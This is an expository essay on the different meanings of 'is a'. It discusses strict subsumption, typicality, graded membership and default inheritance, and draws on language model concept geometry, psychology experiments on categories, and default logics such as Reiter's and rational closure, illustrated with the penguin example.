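# Strict and default "is a" relations in the geometry of language model concepts

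## What is the difference between a strict and a default "is a"?

A penguin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. These sentences put a more specific category (the child category) under a more general one (the parent category), and chains of them form a category hierarchy. Biologists and librarians depend on such hierarchies, and so do people in everyday reasoning. Anyone who hears that an unfamiliar creature is a bird can guess that it has feathers and probably flies.

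Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text. Nobody programs a hierarchy of concepts into them, but their internal numbers appear to contain one. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated vectors for more than 900 categories in Gemma-2B, a small open model, and found that the geometry of the vectors lined up with the hierarchy in a standard lexical database. They got largely similar results on LLaMA-3-8B. Other researchers have proposed different geometric arrangements. Here, "geometric containment" means any relation between vectors or regions that has been proposed as the encoding of "X is a Y".

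The meaning of the containment depends on the meaning of "is a", and the phrase has never had just one. Early artificial intelligence researchers ran into this problem with semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links join concepts. In *What is-a is and isn't* (1983), the computer scientist Ronald Brachman catalogued the common readings of the "is a" link and pointed out differences between systems that looked very similar. He suggested that designers break the link into its components, advice that also applies to vectors.

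### Four claims about penguins and olives

The extension of a category is the set of things that fall under it. In strict subsumption, the extension of the child category lies wholly inside the extension of the parent. "A penguin is a bird" is strict in this sense because every penguin is a bird, and a single penguin that was not a bird would refute it.

A penguin is also an atypical bird. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) distinguishes typicality from degree of membership. Degree of membership, M, runs from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members, while typicality, T, measures how representative an item is of its category. Almost everyone accepts both robins and penguins as birds, so both have M = 1 for "bird", but the robin has the higher T.

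Botanists class olives as fruits, but in everyday use people hesitate over whether an olive is a fruit at all, while they don't hesitate over whether a penguin is a bird. For olives, M itself may lie between 0 and 1, which is called graded membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had students make category decisions in two separate sessions. The students disagreed with each other about items of middling typicality and often changed their own answers. A textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*, illustrates the experiment with questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?"

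Typicality and membership may still have a common source. Hampton thinks both depend on one scale of similarity, a view close to prototype theory (the idea that people judge members of a category by their similarity to a central representation of it). He compares this to marking students. A teacher can award a pass or fail and a finer grade on the same basis, and two students who pass may have very different marks. If he is right, a single number inside a person or a model could represent typicality, and membership could depend on whether that number passes a cut-off. Claims about typicality and membership would still differ, just as "she barely passed" means something different from "she passed".

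The last of the four claims, that birds fly, is a generic, a general statement that tolerates exceptions and has no quantifier such as "all" or "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates the missing quantifier with the question "How many ravens are black?" "All" or "most" can answer it, but "ravens are black" can't. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, points out that the meaning of generics is disputed, although every known human language has them.

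An exception to a generic is a member of the category that lacks the property, as penguins are to "birds fly". *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more widely. In that paper, "stars produce light" is an exception to "stars produce radiation" because it counters the idea that stars produce only radiation. This exception doesn't involve a star that produces no radiation, so the wider sense is not relevant to whether every member of a category has a property.

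People use many generics as defaults. They assume a bird flies unless they learn something more specific about it, a pattern called default (or defeasible) inheritance. Because a generic is a sentence and a default is a way of drawing conclusions, people can accept a generic without using it as a default. For example, "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is an acceptable generic, but few people would conclude from it that the tick on their sleeve is a carrier.

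| Claim | Example | Does it allow exceptions? | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict subsumption | Every penguin is a bird | No | No |
| Typicality | A penguin is a poorer example of a bird than a robin is | Not applicable: it compares members and generalises over nothing | Yes |
| Graded membership | An olive is perhaps a fruit | Not applicable: a borderline case is in doubt, and an exception is a definite member | Yes |
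| Default inheritance | Birds fly, but penguins do not | Yes | Not necessarily: the property passes down or something blocks it |

### Membership and properties are separate questions

The entries in the table are consistent with each other. A penguin can be a full member of "bird", a poor example of one, and flightless at once, and the olive's uncertain status as a fruit doesn't affect this.

A penguin is an exception to "birds can fly" only because it is fully a bird. Allaway and colleagues define an exception to this statement as something that is a bird and cannot fly. A brick cannot fly either, but it is not an exception because it is not a bird. So the example that looks most like evidence for a loose "is a" between penguin and bird depends on a strict one.

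Asking whether an "is a" relation is strict or defeasible therefore combines two questions. The first is whether everything in the child category belongs to the parent category. The second, which has to be asked separately for each property of the parent, is whether the child inherits it. All penguins are birds, so the link between the two categories is strict. Penguins inherit a backbone, which every bird has, but they don't inherit the ability to fly, which most birds have. If a model outputs that penguins can't fly, this tells us something about how it handles flight, but leaves open how it encodes the link between "penguin" and "bird".

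Category membership can also be a default. "Dogs are pets" links two category nouns, just as "dogs are mammals" does, but it holds even though some dogs are strays or wild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the truth of "dogs are mammals" seems to require that all dogs be mammals, while "ravens are black" allows exceptions. English gives all of these sentences the same form, so a system that learns from text has to pick up the difference, if it does, from other evidence, such as what else people say about strays or how they react to a white raven.

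### What new information can cancel

Logicians distinguish strict conclusions from default ones by adding premises and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This test does not depend on how confident anyone is.

If Polly is a penguin and every penguin is a bird, then Polly is a bird. This conclusion still follows if we add that Polly cannot fly, swims well and looks nothing like a robin. In general, if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. This property is called monotonicity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes the inferences of classical logic as ones that new information can never undo.

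From "Polly is a bird" and "birds fly", it is reasonable to conclude that Polly flies. If we then learn that Polly is a penguin, we have to withdraw that conclusion, even though Polly is still a bird and "birds fly" is still acceptable. The 2005 encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* stresses that in such cases a conclusion can be withdrawn without giving up any of the original premises. The test only works if those premises are kept. People sometimes withdraw strict conclusions too, for instance when they discover that Polly is a plastic toy, but then they have given up the premise that Polly is a penguin.

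Allaway and colleagues show how ignoring the difference can lead a system from acceptable premises to a false conclusion. From "a penguin is a bird" and "birds can fly", it derives "penguins can fly", because it treats "birds can fly" as "all birds can fly". Logicians have built formal systems that handle defaults properly by stating when more specific information blocks a rule.

The test can also be applied to a model. Suppose a prompt contains the word "penguin" and also describes a flightless, swimming, black-and-white creature. If the description lowers the model's confidence that a penguin is a bird, then its "is a" behaves like something weaker than strict subsumption. If the description lowers only the model's confidence that the creature flies, the membership link can still be strict. A small drop in confidence about membership is harder to interpret, because it could come from typicality,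 real uncertainty about membership, or sensitivity to wording.

### Words and contexts as vectors

To look for these relations inside a model, researchers have to examine its vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A language model converts the text it has received so far, the context, into a vector that we can call its state. It also stores a vector, called an unembedding vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 unembedding vectors.

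The model predicts the next token by comparing its state with each unembedding vector. The comparison is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Park and colleagues write λ(x) for the state that the context x produces at the final layer, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y is then

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

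where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The exponential makes all the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

Many researchers suppose that a feature such as "is about a bird" corresponds to a direction in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues require that adding such a direction to the state raise the probability that the output has the feature, without changing the probabilities of other features that can vary independently. For example, the language of a text can vary independently of the sex of the person it describes. How far a vector extends along a direction is its projection, which is again an inner product.

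A toy model with invented numbers has a vocabulary of three words, with the unembedding vectors (3, 1) for "robin", (3, 0) for "penguin" and (0, 1) for "hammer". The first coordinate is the bird direction, so the projections of the three words onto it are 3, 3 and 0. In a context that puts the model in the state (2, 1), the inner products are 7, 6 and 1, and the formula turns them into probabilities of about 73, 27 and 0.2 per cent. Moving the state one unit along the bird direction, to (3, 1), changes the inner products to 10, 9 and 1. The probability of "hammer" falls almost to zero, but the odds of "robin" against "penguin" stay at about 2.7 to 1 because the move raises the inner products of both birds by the same amount.

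If the vector for "penguin" were (2.5, 0) instead, each unit of push would favour "robin" over "penguin" by a factor of about 1.6. So if "penguin" projects less far onto the bird direction than "robin" does, the model mentions penguins less often relative to robins as its state points more strongly towards birds. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether to call this typicality or partial membership. Projections are continuous, so they will nearly always differ a little from word to word, even when membership in the category has no degrees.

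Park and colleagues study only this last step, where the model combines state and unembedding vectors. Researchers can also read vectors from earlier layers, but the formula does not apply directly there, and they need separate evidence to link a direction to what the model writes next.

### WordNet

Most of these studies use WordNet, a hand-built English lexical database, as their reference hierarchy. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets, and "is a" links connect each noun synset to a more general one, so "dog" leads through "mammal" to "animal". Park and colleagues treated each synset as a category and gathered all the words in the synsets below it. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. A category as narrow as "penguin" has too few words to qualify, so "penguin" appears in such a study only as one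 of the bird words and has no category vector of its own.

They then defined one category as subordinate to another when its set of words is a subset of the other's. The way the word sets were gathered guarantees that every word below "mammal" is also below "animal". WordNet's "is a" links are strict by design. A word either has a path up to "fruit" or does not, and the database cannot record anything in between. It treats robins and penguins equally as birds, and an "is a" link cannot represent a property, such as flight, that most members have and some lack.

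The word sets are also only stand-ins for extensions, because they contain words, while the extension of "bird" contains birds. The word "crane" can mean a bird or a lifting machine, and a model has to use one unembedding vector for both meanings. A low projection of that vector onto the bird direction would be weak evidence of how typical a bird a crane is.

A match between a model's geometry and WordNet is therefore weaker evidence for strictness than it looks. Suppose every bird word projects further onto the bird direction than every other word, with "robin" far out and "penguin" only just past "hammer". This separation agrees perfectly with WordNet, but the projections could still measure typicality, with a gap between the least typical birds and the other words. Testing this would require comparing the order of the words with human typicality ratings. Testing for graded membership would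 require borderline cases like the olive, which a yes-or-no reference list cannot supply, and testing for default inheritance would require a property that the robin inherits and the penguin does not. So when researchers report that one concept lies inside another, it may be unclear which of the four claims they have shown.

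## What did psychologists find about typical members, borderline members and exceptions?

Testing a model for typicality or graded membership requires human judgements. Psychologists have collected these since the early 1970s, mostly by asking students to rate words or sentences.

### Typicality ratings and family resemblance

Eleanor Rosch, the founder of prototype theory, asked people to rate how well each member of a category fitted their idea or image of what the category name meant. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis reported that people gave these ratings reliably and that the ratings predicted performance in several other tasks. The best-known measure is response time. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, though they answer yes to both.

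Rosch and Mervis studied why some members of a category seem more typical than others. They collected lists of attributes for the members of each category and gave every attribute a weight equal to the number of members that share it. A member's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. In an invented category of three birds, the robin and the sparrow have feathers, fly and sing, while the penguin has feathers and swims. Feathers get a weight of 3, flying and singing 2 each, and swimming 1, so the robin and the sparrow score 7 and the penguin scores 4. In the real data, people rated members with higher scores as more typical. A category can have this structure even if no attribute is common to all its members.

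The researchers have to decide which animals are birds before they can count shared attributes, so a low score for the penguin can't show that it is only partly a bird. Rosch's ratings can't show this either, because she asked people how well each item fit their idea or image of the category. Researchers have since compared ratings of this kind with the vectors of language models, and those comparisons have the same limit.

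### Disagreement about borderline members

McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 Princeton students to judge, yes or no, whether items belonged to categories. The students judged 540 item-category pairs in two sessions, and a separate group of 24 rated how typical each item was of its category. The students wavered over items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, but they agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions.

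If each person drew a sharp boundary in a different place, that would easily explain why people disagree with each other, but not so easily why one person gives two answers to the same question. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear boundary between members and non-members. However, someone who believes there is a correct answer but doesn't know it may also guess yes one week and no the next, so the data show which items people waver on but don't fully settle why.

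Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) found that people's category judgements were no more all-or-none in a technical context than in a pragmatic one. So people don't seem to waver over borderline cases just because they haven't been told what the classification is for, or to keep a sharper category for technical use.

### Some odd numbers are better than others

Many readers of Rosch's work inferred that because people rate some birds as better examples than others, membership in "bird" must itself come in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested this inference in *What some concepts might not be*, using categories for which everyone knows whether membership comes in degrees.

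Psychologists chose categories that have a definition, including "odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure", and gave people the usual task of rating how good an example each member is. People readily rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, and they tended to confirm more quickly that the better examples were members. The psychologists also asked people directly whether membership in these categories is a matter of degree. People answered that a whole number is either odd or not, but the same people still went on to rate some odd numbers as better examples than others.

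Graded ratings are not enough to show that a category has graded membership. Odd numbers receive graded ratings, but oddness does not come in degrees, and the people who gave the ratings agree that it doesn't. Differences in response time and graded projections in a model are not enough either.

The argument removes one kind of evidence for graded membership in "furniture", but it does not affect the other kind, which is that people change their minds from week to week about whether bookends are furniture. People who can divide by two do not change their minds about whether 57 is odd, so the argument does not show that every category is as sharp as "odd number".

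Prototype theorists can use this difference in their reply. On Hampton's single scale of similarity, membership rises from 0 to 1 only in a band around the cut-off. Robins and penguins are both well above the band for birds, while bookends fall inside the band for furniture, where people hesitate. A category with an explicit rule needs no cut-off on a scale of similarity, so its typicality ratings can vary without affecting membership. Hampton (1998) also stresses that the concepts of "fish" and "bird" in this theory are the average person's, not the biologist's.

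The reply preserves prototype theory as an account of furniture, but it means accepting that people can have a prototype for a category and still decide membership some other way. Since this is possible for "odd number", researchers have to show for each other category that people decide by similarity. It is unclear whether people do this for "bird", because they recognise most birds by how they look but defer to biologists about the strange ones.

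People also apply definite rules less consistently than they describe them. Gary Lupyan and others later found that educated adults agree more readily that an equilateral triangle is a triangle than that a scalene one is, though both have three sides. So a person can be slightly less willing to affirm that something belongs to a category even if they would define that category strictly.

### A car seat is a chair, and chairs are furniture

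Armstrong and colleagues defended sharp categories by looking at single categories. In a hierarchy, the links between categories must also be transitive, meaning that if every X is a Y and every Y is a Z, then every X is a Z. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases where people accept both premises but reject the conclusion.

In his first experiment, 20 students used a seven-point scale to judge whether each of 80 objects belonged to a smaller category, such as "chair", "bed" or "lamp". They then judged whether the same objects, and the smaller categories themselves, were furniture. All 20 accepted chairs as furniture. Ten judged a car seat to be a chair but not furniture, while eight judged it to be both. For a ski-lift chair, 13 students judged it to be a chair but not furniture, and three judged it to be both.

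A second experiment, with 22 students, extended the result to other categories. Seventeen students accepted birds as a kind of pet, and all 17 classed a vulture as a bird but not as a pet. Fifteen accepted clocks as a kind of furniture, and 14 of these classed Big Ben as a clock but not as furniture. Among all cases where a student had accepted one category as a kind of the other, such answers made up 22 per cent in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the second. These percentages don't measure how common such cases are in everyday thought, because Hampton picked the objects so that about a quarter would produce such answers.

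In the second experiment, the students judged the upper link again after classifying all the objects that counted against it, and they were as confident as before, so carelessness alone does not explain their answers. Hampton concluded that they took "true" to mean "generally speaking, typically true", and so read "chairs are furniture" as a generic, as most people read "birds fly". He expected most of them to say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture, but he did not ask them.

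Some students may have broken the chain because the middle word changed its meaning. A rocky ledge, for example, may be a "shelf" only in a loose sense that has no connection with furniture. Hampton reasoned that if this were the only cause, students who kept to the furniture sense throughout would say that the ledge is neither a shelf nor furniture. He took the 44 objects on which opinion was most divided and looked at the students who had *not* broken the chain. They answered "neither" 230 times, as this explanation predicts, but they also answered "both" 232 times. By his estimate, a change of meaning could explain at most about half of the objects. It explains the car seat badly, since only one student said "neither".

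Similarity explains the pattern more naturally. Chairs may count as furniture because they have legs and stand in people's homes, and car seats may count as chairs because they have a back and people sit on them. These two sets of features don't overlap much, so car seats have little in common with furniture. Similarly, two towns can each be within ten kilometres of a third but fifteen kilometres from each other.

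These results are hard to reconcile with any strict hierarchy of everyday categories. If one region lies inside a second, and the second lies inside a third, the first must also lie inside the third, so nested regions cannot represent what the ten students said about car seats. The word sets that Park and colleagues built from WordNet follow the same rule. However, most of Hampton's categories, such as "pet", "tool" and "kitchen utensil", group things by use or role. He also cites a botanical case from work on folk classification, in which people consider a scrub oak an oak but not a tree, although they call an oak a kind of tree. He did not test the chain from penguin to bird to animal, which may well hold for nearly everyone.

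### Passing a new property to robins and penguins

Hierarchies are useful mainly because categories can inherit properties from the categories above them. Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed in 1969 that people store categories as a network of linked nodes, with "canary" linked to "bird" and "bird" linked to "animal". A property such as breathing needs to be stored only once, with "animal". To confirm that canaries breathe, a person follows the links from "canary" up to "animal". If memory works this way, robins and penguins should inherit a property of birds equally well, because both are linked to "bird".

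Most of the evidence for this proposal came from response times. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012) note in *Semantic Memory Redux* that past work relied on how long people take to confirm sentences such as "All birds are animals" or "Canaries breathe", and that confounding factors complicate the results. People may confirm a sentence quickly because they have often seen its words together, however many links there are between them.

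Steven Sloman used arguments instead of single sentences. When told that all birds have an unfamiliar anatomical feature, people find the conclusion that all robins have it more convincing than the conclusion that all penguins do, even though they agree that penguins are birds. Someone who reasons from membership alone should find both conclusions certain, because both animals are birds. *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments in which people did not consistently apply the principle that a category inherits the properties of the categories above it. The experiments used natural categories and properties that people could not readily explain. Researchers have since given versions of the task to language models.

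His own account, set out in *Feature-based induction* (1993), replaces the links with a measure of overlap. Write F(P) for the list of features of the category in the premise and F(C) for that of the category in the conclusion, with a number for each feature. For an argument with one premise,

strength = F(P) · F(C) / |F(C)|²,

where the top line is the inner product and the bottom line is the inner product of F(C) with itself. The result measures how much of the conclusion category the premise category covers. Suppose that the features are feathers, a beak, flight and swimming, and that "bird" and "robin" both have the list (1, 1, 1, 0) while "penguin" has (1, 1, 0, 1). These values are invented. The argument from birds to robins then has a strength of 3/3, or 1, and the argument from birds to penguins has a strength of 2/3.

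This calculation doesn't check whether a penguin is a bird. That is its main difference from Collins and Quillian's network, which relies entirely on the link from penguin to bird and doesn't use similarity. It is also why the account doesn't explain how people can use their knowledge that penguins are birds when they stop to think.

One defense of the network is that people may be slightly less sure that penguins are birds, and that this doubt carries over to what they infer from it. Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, cite work by Calvillo and Revlin, who found that people have less confidence in "All A are B" when A is an atypical kind of B. If so, Sloman's results would reflect both weaker confidence in membership and weaker inheritance, and a yes-or-no question about whether penguins are birds would be too coarse to reveal the weaker confidence.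 To separate the two, an experimenter has to measure confidence in the membership link and in the inherited property on the same scale.

### Do stereotypes serve as defaults?

Sloman's properties were unfamiliar. For familiar properties, such as the whiteness of doves, prototype theory offers a simple account of default inheritance. A category's prototype, or stereotype, includes its typical properties, and people assume by default that unfamiliar subcategories have them too.

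Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, argued that people don't do this. They wrote 40 sentences about typical properties and made three more versions of each by adding modifiers to the noun. They chose modifiers that should not affect the property. Then they had 40 people rate how likely each sentence was to be true, from 1 to 10. Jönsson and Hampton repeated the experiment with 29 students in London and got almost the same means.

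| Version | Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Atypical modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two atypical modifiers | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

If people carried the stereotype over unchanged, the four ratings should be equal. Connolly and colleagues took the decline as evidence for a rival account, in which the mind combines "Peruvian" and "duck" without consulting any stereotype. On this account, we learn from the combination only that the thing is Peruvian and a duck, and we then use general knowledge to form any other beliefs about it. They added that defaulting to the stereotype would be a poor strategy, because each extra modifier makes the case less ordinary.

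Jönsson and Hampton pointed out in their reply, *On prototypes as defaults* (2007), that nobody in the original experiment had compared the two versions of a sentence. They showed 40 students both versions side by side, and the students called them equally likely in 69 per cent of cases with a typical modifier, 62 per cent with an atypical one and 60 per cent with two. When students preferred the plain sentence, the researchers asked them why. The most common reason, at 45 per cent, was that the modifier was pointless. One student explained that all penguins are flightless and live in cold climates, so you might as well just say "penguins". Another 19 per cent drew on knowledge, for instance that someone preparing a catfish for the table would remove its whiskers. Only 14 per cent simply expressed doubt about the subcategory, for instance about what colour Brazilian doves might be.

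People also relied on the stereotype to some extent when rating the sentences. If they had ignored it, a property's rating for ducks in general should not help to predict its rating for baby ducks. Strößner (2021), in *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements*, reanalysed the data of Connolly and colleagues and found that ratings of the plain sentences had a correlation of 0.71 with ratings of those with a typical modifier, and 0.60 with ratings of those with an atypical one. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none.) Jönsson and Hampton's correlations were weaker, at 0.26 and 0.41, and the first was not statistically significant.

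Inheriting a property from a category can be a sensible strategy, even if you trust the property less for the subgroup. If all you know about Lithuanian strawberries is that they are strawberries, your best estimate of the proportion with seeds is the proportion among strawberries in general. You should be less confident in this estimate if Lithuanian strawberries are a tiny part of the whole, since small groups can be unusual. Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people actually reason like this.

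Jönsson and Hampton conclude that the ratings are incompatible with a theory in which subcategories inherit every typical property at full strength. But they concede that the two-stage account of Connolly and colleagues can accommodate all the reasons the students gave, and that neither of the two prototype models they examined explains why atypical modifiers lower the ratings more than typical ones. The evidence counts against a default that passes properties down unchanged, but it does not rule out a more cautious one.

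Modifiers affect more than defaults, so they are a risky way to tell strict relations from loose ones. Jönsson and Hampton found that people who expressed a preference thought it more likely that all strawberries have seeds than that all Lithuanian strawberries do, although the second follows from the first. According to Strößner's review, adding "jungle" lowers the rating of "ravens are birds" as much as that of "ravens are black". Made-up adjectives have a similar effect, but they can also raise the rating of an unlikely sentence. For example, people found "plary whales are small" more plausible than "whales are small". A modifier seems to pull answers towards the middle of the scale whatever the sentence is about. So if irrelevant details lower a language model's confidence that a penguin is a bird, this alone doesn't show that the model's "is a" relation is loose, because people show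 the same drop with ravens.

Strößner tested sentences with modifiers that count strongly against the property. In some, such as "heated cellars are cold", the property is typical of the noun. In others, such as "heated kitchens are cold", the noun has no typical link to the property. Without modifiers, people had accepted 96 per cent of the sentences with a typical link and 25 per cent of the others. With modifiers, acceptance fell to 19 and 15 per cent. A further experiment used modifiers that tend to remove the thing from its category altogether, as in "paper pearls are expensive". People accepted 17 and 16 per cent of these sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

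If understanding the word "cellar" automatically brought coldness to mind, people should have found it harder to reject the sentence about heated cellars. Strößner concludes that people infer a subcategory's typical properties from its category when they lack more specific knowledge, which is close to what logicians mean by a default. She warns that her case rests largely on the absence of a difference, although the differences she did find are far too small to explain the strong correlations in the earlier experiments.

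## How does logic handle rules with exceptions?

A rule that begins with "all" is false if it has even one exception. For example, the sentences "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies" together imply that there are no penguins, because any penguin would have to fly, as a bird, and also not fly, as a penguin.

We could give up "all birds fly", but then we could no longer guess that an unfamiliar bird flies. We could also write the exceptions into the rule: all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, chicks, birds with broken wings and so on. But the list has no obvious end, and we would have to establish that Polly is none of these things before we could use the rule.

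Around 1980, artificial intelligence researchers began to design logics in which a rule can be stated without listing its exceptions, yet does not apply in exceptional cases. "Defeasible" has an exact meaning in these logics because the premises determine both which conclusions follow and which further premises would cancel them.

### Reiter's default logic

Raymond Reiter published his default logic in 1980. It states strict facts as ordinary sentences and adds rules of inference of the form

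A(x) : B(x) / B(x).

A rule with exceptions lets us conclude B if we have concluded A and if B is consistent with everything we have concluded so far. For "birds fly", A is "x is a bird" and B is "x flies".

We can repair the penguin example by making "all birds fly" a default and keeping the other two sentences strict. If we know only that Polly is a bird, nothing conflicts with her flying, so we conclude that she flies. If we know that she is a penguin, it follows from the strict sentences that she is a bird and doesn't fly. The default then doesn't apply, because its conclusion would contradict what we know. The three sentences therefore no longer imply that there are no penguins.

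The exception is harder to handle if "penguins don't fly" is a default too. Both defaults are then available for Polly, and whichever we apply first blocks the other. Reiter's logic allows both outcomes as separate sets of conclusions, called extensions, and doesn't rank the one in which she doesn't fly above the other. Whoever writes the rules can add that ranking, for example by letting the bird rule apply only if it is consistent to suppose that Polly is not a penguin. But Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* that each new default may then require re-examining all the older ones. They also object that Reiter's logic doesn't explain what a default means. Someone can adopt "birds fly" and "birds don't fly" together as defaults without contradiction.

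### Ranking worlds by normality

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) starts from the conclusions a sensible reasoner should draw. One of its principles is that learning something you already expected should not change your other expectations. If you expect rain tonight and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, you should still expect Fireball to win once the rain starts. Default logic sometimes violates this principle.

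They then described a kind of model that satisfies it, in which the reasoner orders the possible states of the world from more to less normal. The reasoner concludes B from A if B is true in all the most normal states in which A is true. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor studied the case in which the states fall into numbered ranks, with rank 0 the most normal.

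Polly may or may not be a bird, may or may not be a penguin, and may or may not fly, which makes eight possible worlds. Kraus and colleagues represent a strict rule by leaving out every world that breaks it. "All penguins are birds" removes the two worlds in which Polly is a penguin but not a bird. The other six need ranks that fit the defaults "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly".

Many rankings would fit. The standard choice, as *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) explains, makes as many worlds as possible as normal as the available knowledge allows. Logicians call the resulting set of conclusions the rational closure. Lehmann and Magidor's procedure for finding it uses the contradiction from the start of this section:

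1. Read every default as if it began with "all". If the rules now imply that there are no members of some category, that category is exceptional. Penguins are exceptional and birds are not.
2. Give rank 0 to every world that breaks none of the rules.
3. Set aside the rules about unexceptional categories, here "birds fly". Give rank 1 to every remaining world that breaks none of the rules that are left, and continue in the same way.

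| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Polly is a flying bird but not a penguin; Polly is a flying non-bird, such as a bat; Polly is a flightless non-bird, such as a dog |
| 1 | Polly is a flightless bird but not a penguin; Polly is a flightless penguin |
| 2 | Polly is a flying penguin |

The rank of a description is the rank of the most normal world that fits it. We can conclude B from A by default if "A and not B" has a higher rank than A. "Bird" has rank 0 and "flightless bird" has rank 1, so birds fly by default. "Penguin" has rank 1 and "flying penguin" has rank 2, so penguins don't fly by default. We rightly can't conclude "penguin" from "flightless bird", because a flightless bird of another kind, such as an ostrich, also has rank 1.

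### More specific information wins

When two defaults conflict, most people think the one about the narrower category should take precedence. Logicians call this specificity, and Bacchus and colleagues describe it as one of the least controversial requirements on default reasoning. In the ranking above, the penguin rule takes precedence without a priority added by hand, because penguins are birds and every normal penguin breaks a rule about birds.

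Specificity can't decide between the rules for penguins and birds unless a general rule connects the two categories. If Polly is both a penguin and a bird, but we have no such rule, the case resembles a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both. Neither category lies inside the other, so Lehmann and Magidor draw no conclusion about whether someone like Nixon is a pacifist.

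A default reasoner needs the "is a" link to determine which rule to override, but the link doesn't have to be strict. In their versions of the penguin example, Kraus and colleagues and Lehmann and Magidor write "penguins are normally birds" as a default and still conclude that penguins don't fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat inferences with strict and default links as separate patterns. Their "Penguin Principle" uses the premise "all penguins are birds". Their weakened version uses a generic link, such as "college students are adults", with the conflicting rules "adults are employed" and "college students are not employed".

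If a system correctly overrides "birds fly" for penguins, we still don't know whether its link from penguin to bird is strict or a default. We can find out by testing what it concludes when told that Polly is a penguin and that she flies. If the link is strict, she is still a bird. If it is a default, worlds in which she is a penguin but not a bird are allowed again, at rank 2. The most normal worlds that fit the report then include one in which she is not a bird, so we have to withdraw the conclusion that she is.

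### Penguins should still be warm-blooded

Penguins are unusual birds because they don't fly, but this is no reason to doubt that they are warm-blooded. A logical system may still have difficulty drawing that conclusion if "birds are warm-blooded" is only a default. Logicians call this the problem of inheritance by exceptional subclasses. It doesn't arise if the rule is strict, because we then remove all the worlds with cold-blooded birds, and penguins are warm-blooded in every world that remains.

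Lehmann and Magidor's main principle for carrying conclusions over to narrower cases is rational monotonicity. If we conclude C from A by default, and we don't conclude "not B" from A by default, then we should also conclude C from A and B together. This works well for yellow penguins. By default, penguins don't fly, and we have no reason to expect that they aren't yellow, so we conclude that yellow penguins don't fly either.

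For warm blood, A is "bird", B is "penguin" and C is "warm-blooded". We conclude that birds are warm-blooded, but we also conclude by default that a bird is not a penguin, because the most normal birds fly and penguins don't. The condition on B therefore fails, so we can't use the principle to conclude that penguins are warm-blooded.

The ranks show the same gap. Once we include whether Polly is warm-blooded in the description of each world, there are two worlds in which Polly is a flightless penguin, one with warm blood and one with cold. Both have rank 1, because the procedure set aside all the rules about birds in general before it filled that rank. "Cold-blooded penguin" therefore has the same rank as "penguin", so we can't infer whether a penguin is warm-blooded.

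Bacchus and colleagues show that the loss can also extend to defaults that aren't about birds. If we add the default "yellow things are easy to see", rational closure doesn't let us conclude that a yellow penguin is easy to see, even though it is an ordinary yellow thing and unusual only as a bird. Logicians call this the drowning problem.

Lehmann and Magidor knew about the lost inheritance and defended it. Suppose that most Swedes are tall and blond, and that Jon is a short Swede. Under rational closure, we cannot conclude whether Jon is blond. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add this as a new default. But if it had let us conclude that Jon was blond, and we then learned that only half of short Swedes are, we could not remove that conclusion, because "most short Swedes are not blond" would be false and their system has no other kind of statement that could cancel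 it.

The defence is a good one for Jon, but it doesn't help with the yellow penguin, where refusing to answer seems plainly too cautious. One remedy is to compare worlds by the rules they break. A warm-blooded, flightless penguin breaks only "birds fly", while a cold-blooded one also breaks "birds are warm-blooded", so we can count the warm-blooded penguin as more normal. Lehmann proposed such a ranking, called lexicographic closure, in the 1990s. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) also builds on the semantics of rational closure.

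Reiter's default logic avoids this problem because its rules apply one at a time. Polly is a bird, and being warm-blooded is consistent with everything else we know about her, so the rule that birds are warm-blooded applies. Rational closure doesn't support that conclusion, but it does let specific rules override general ones, which default logic can do only with additions.

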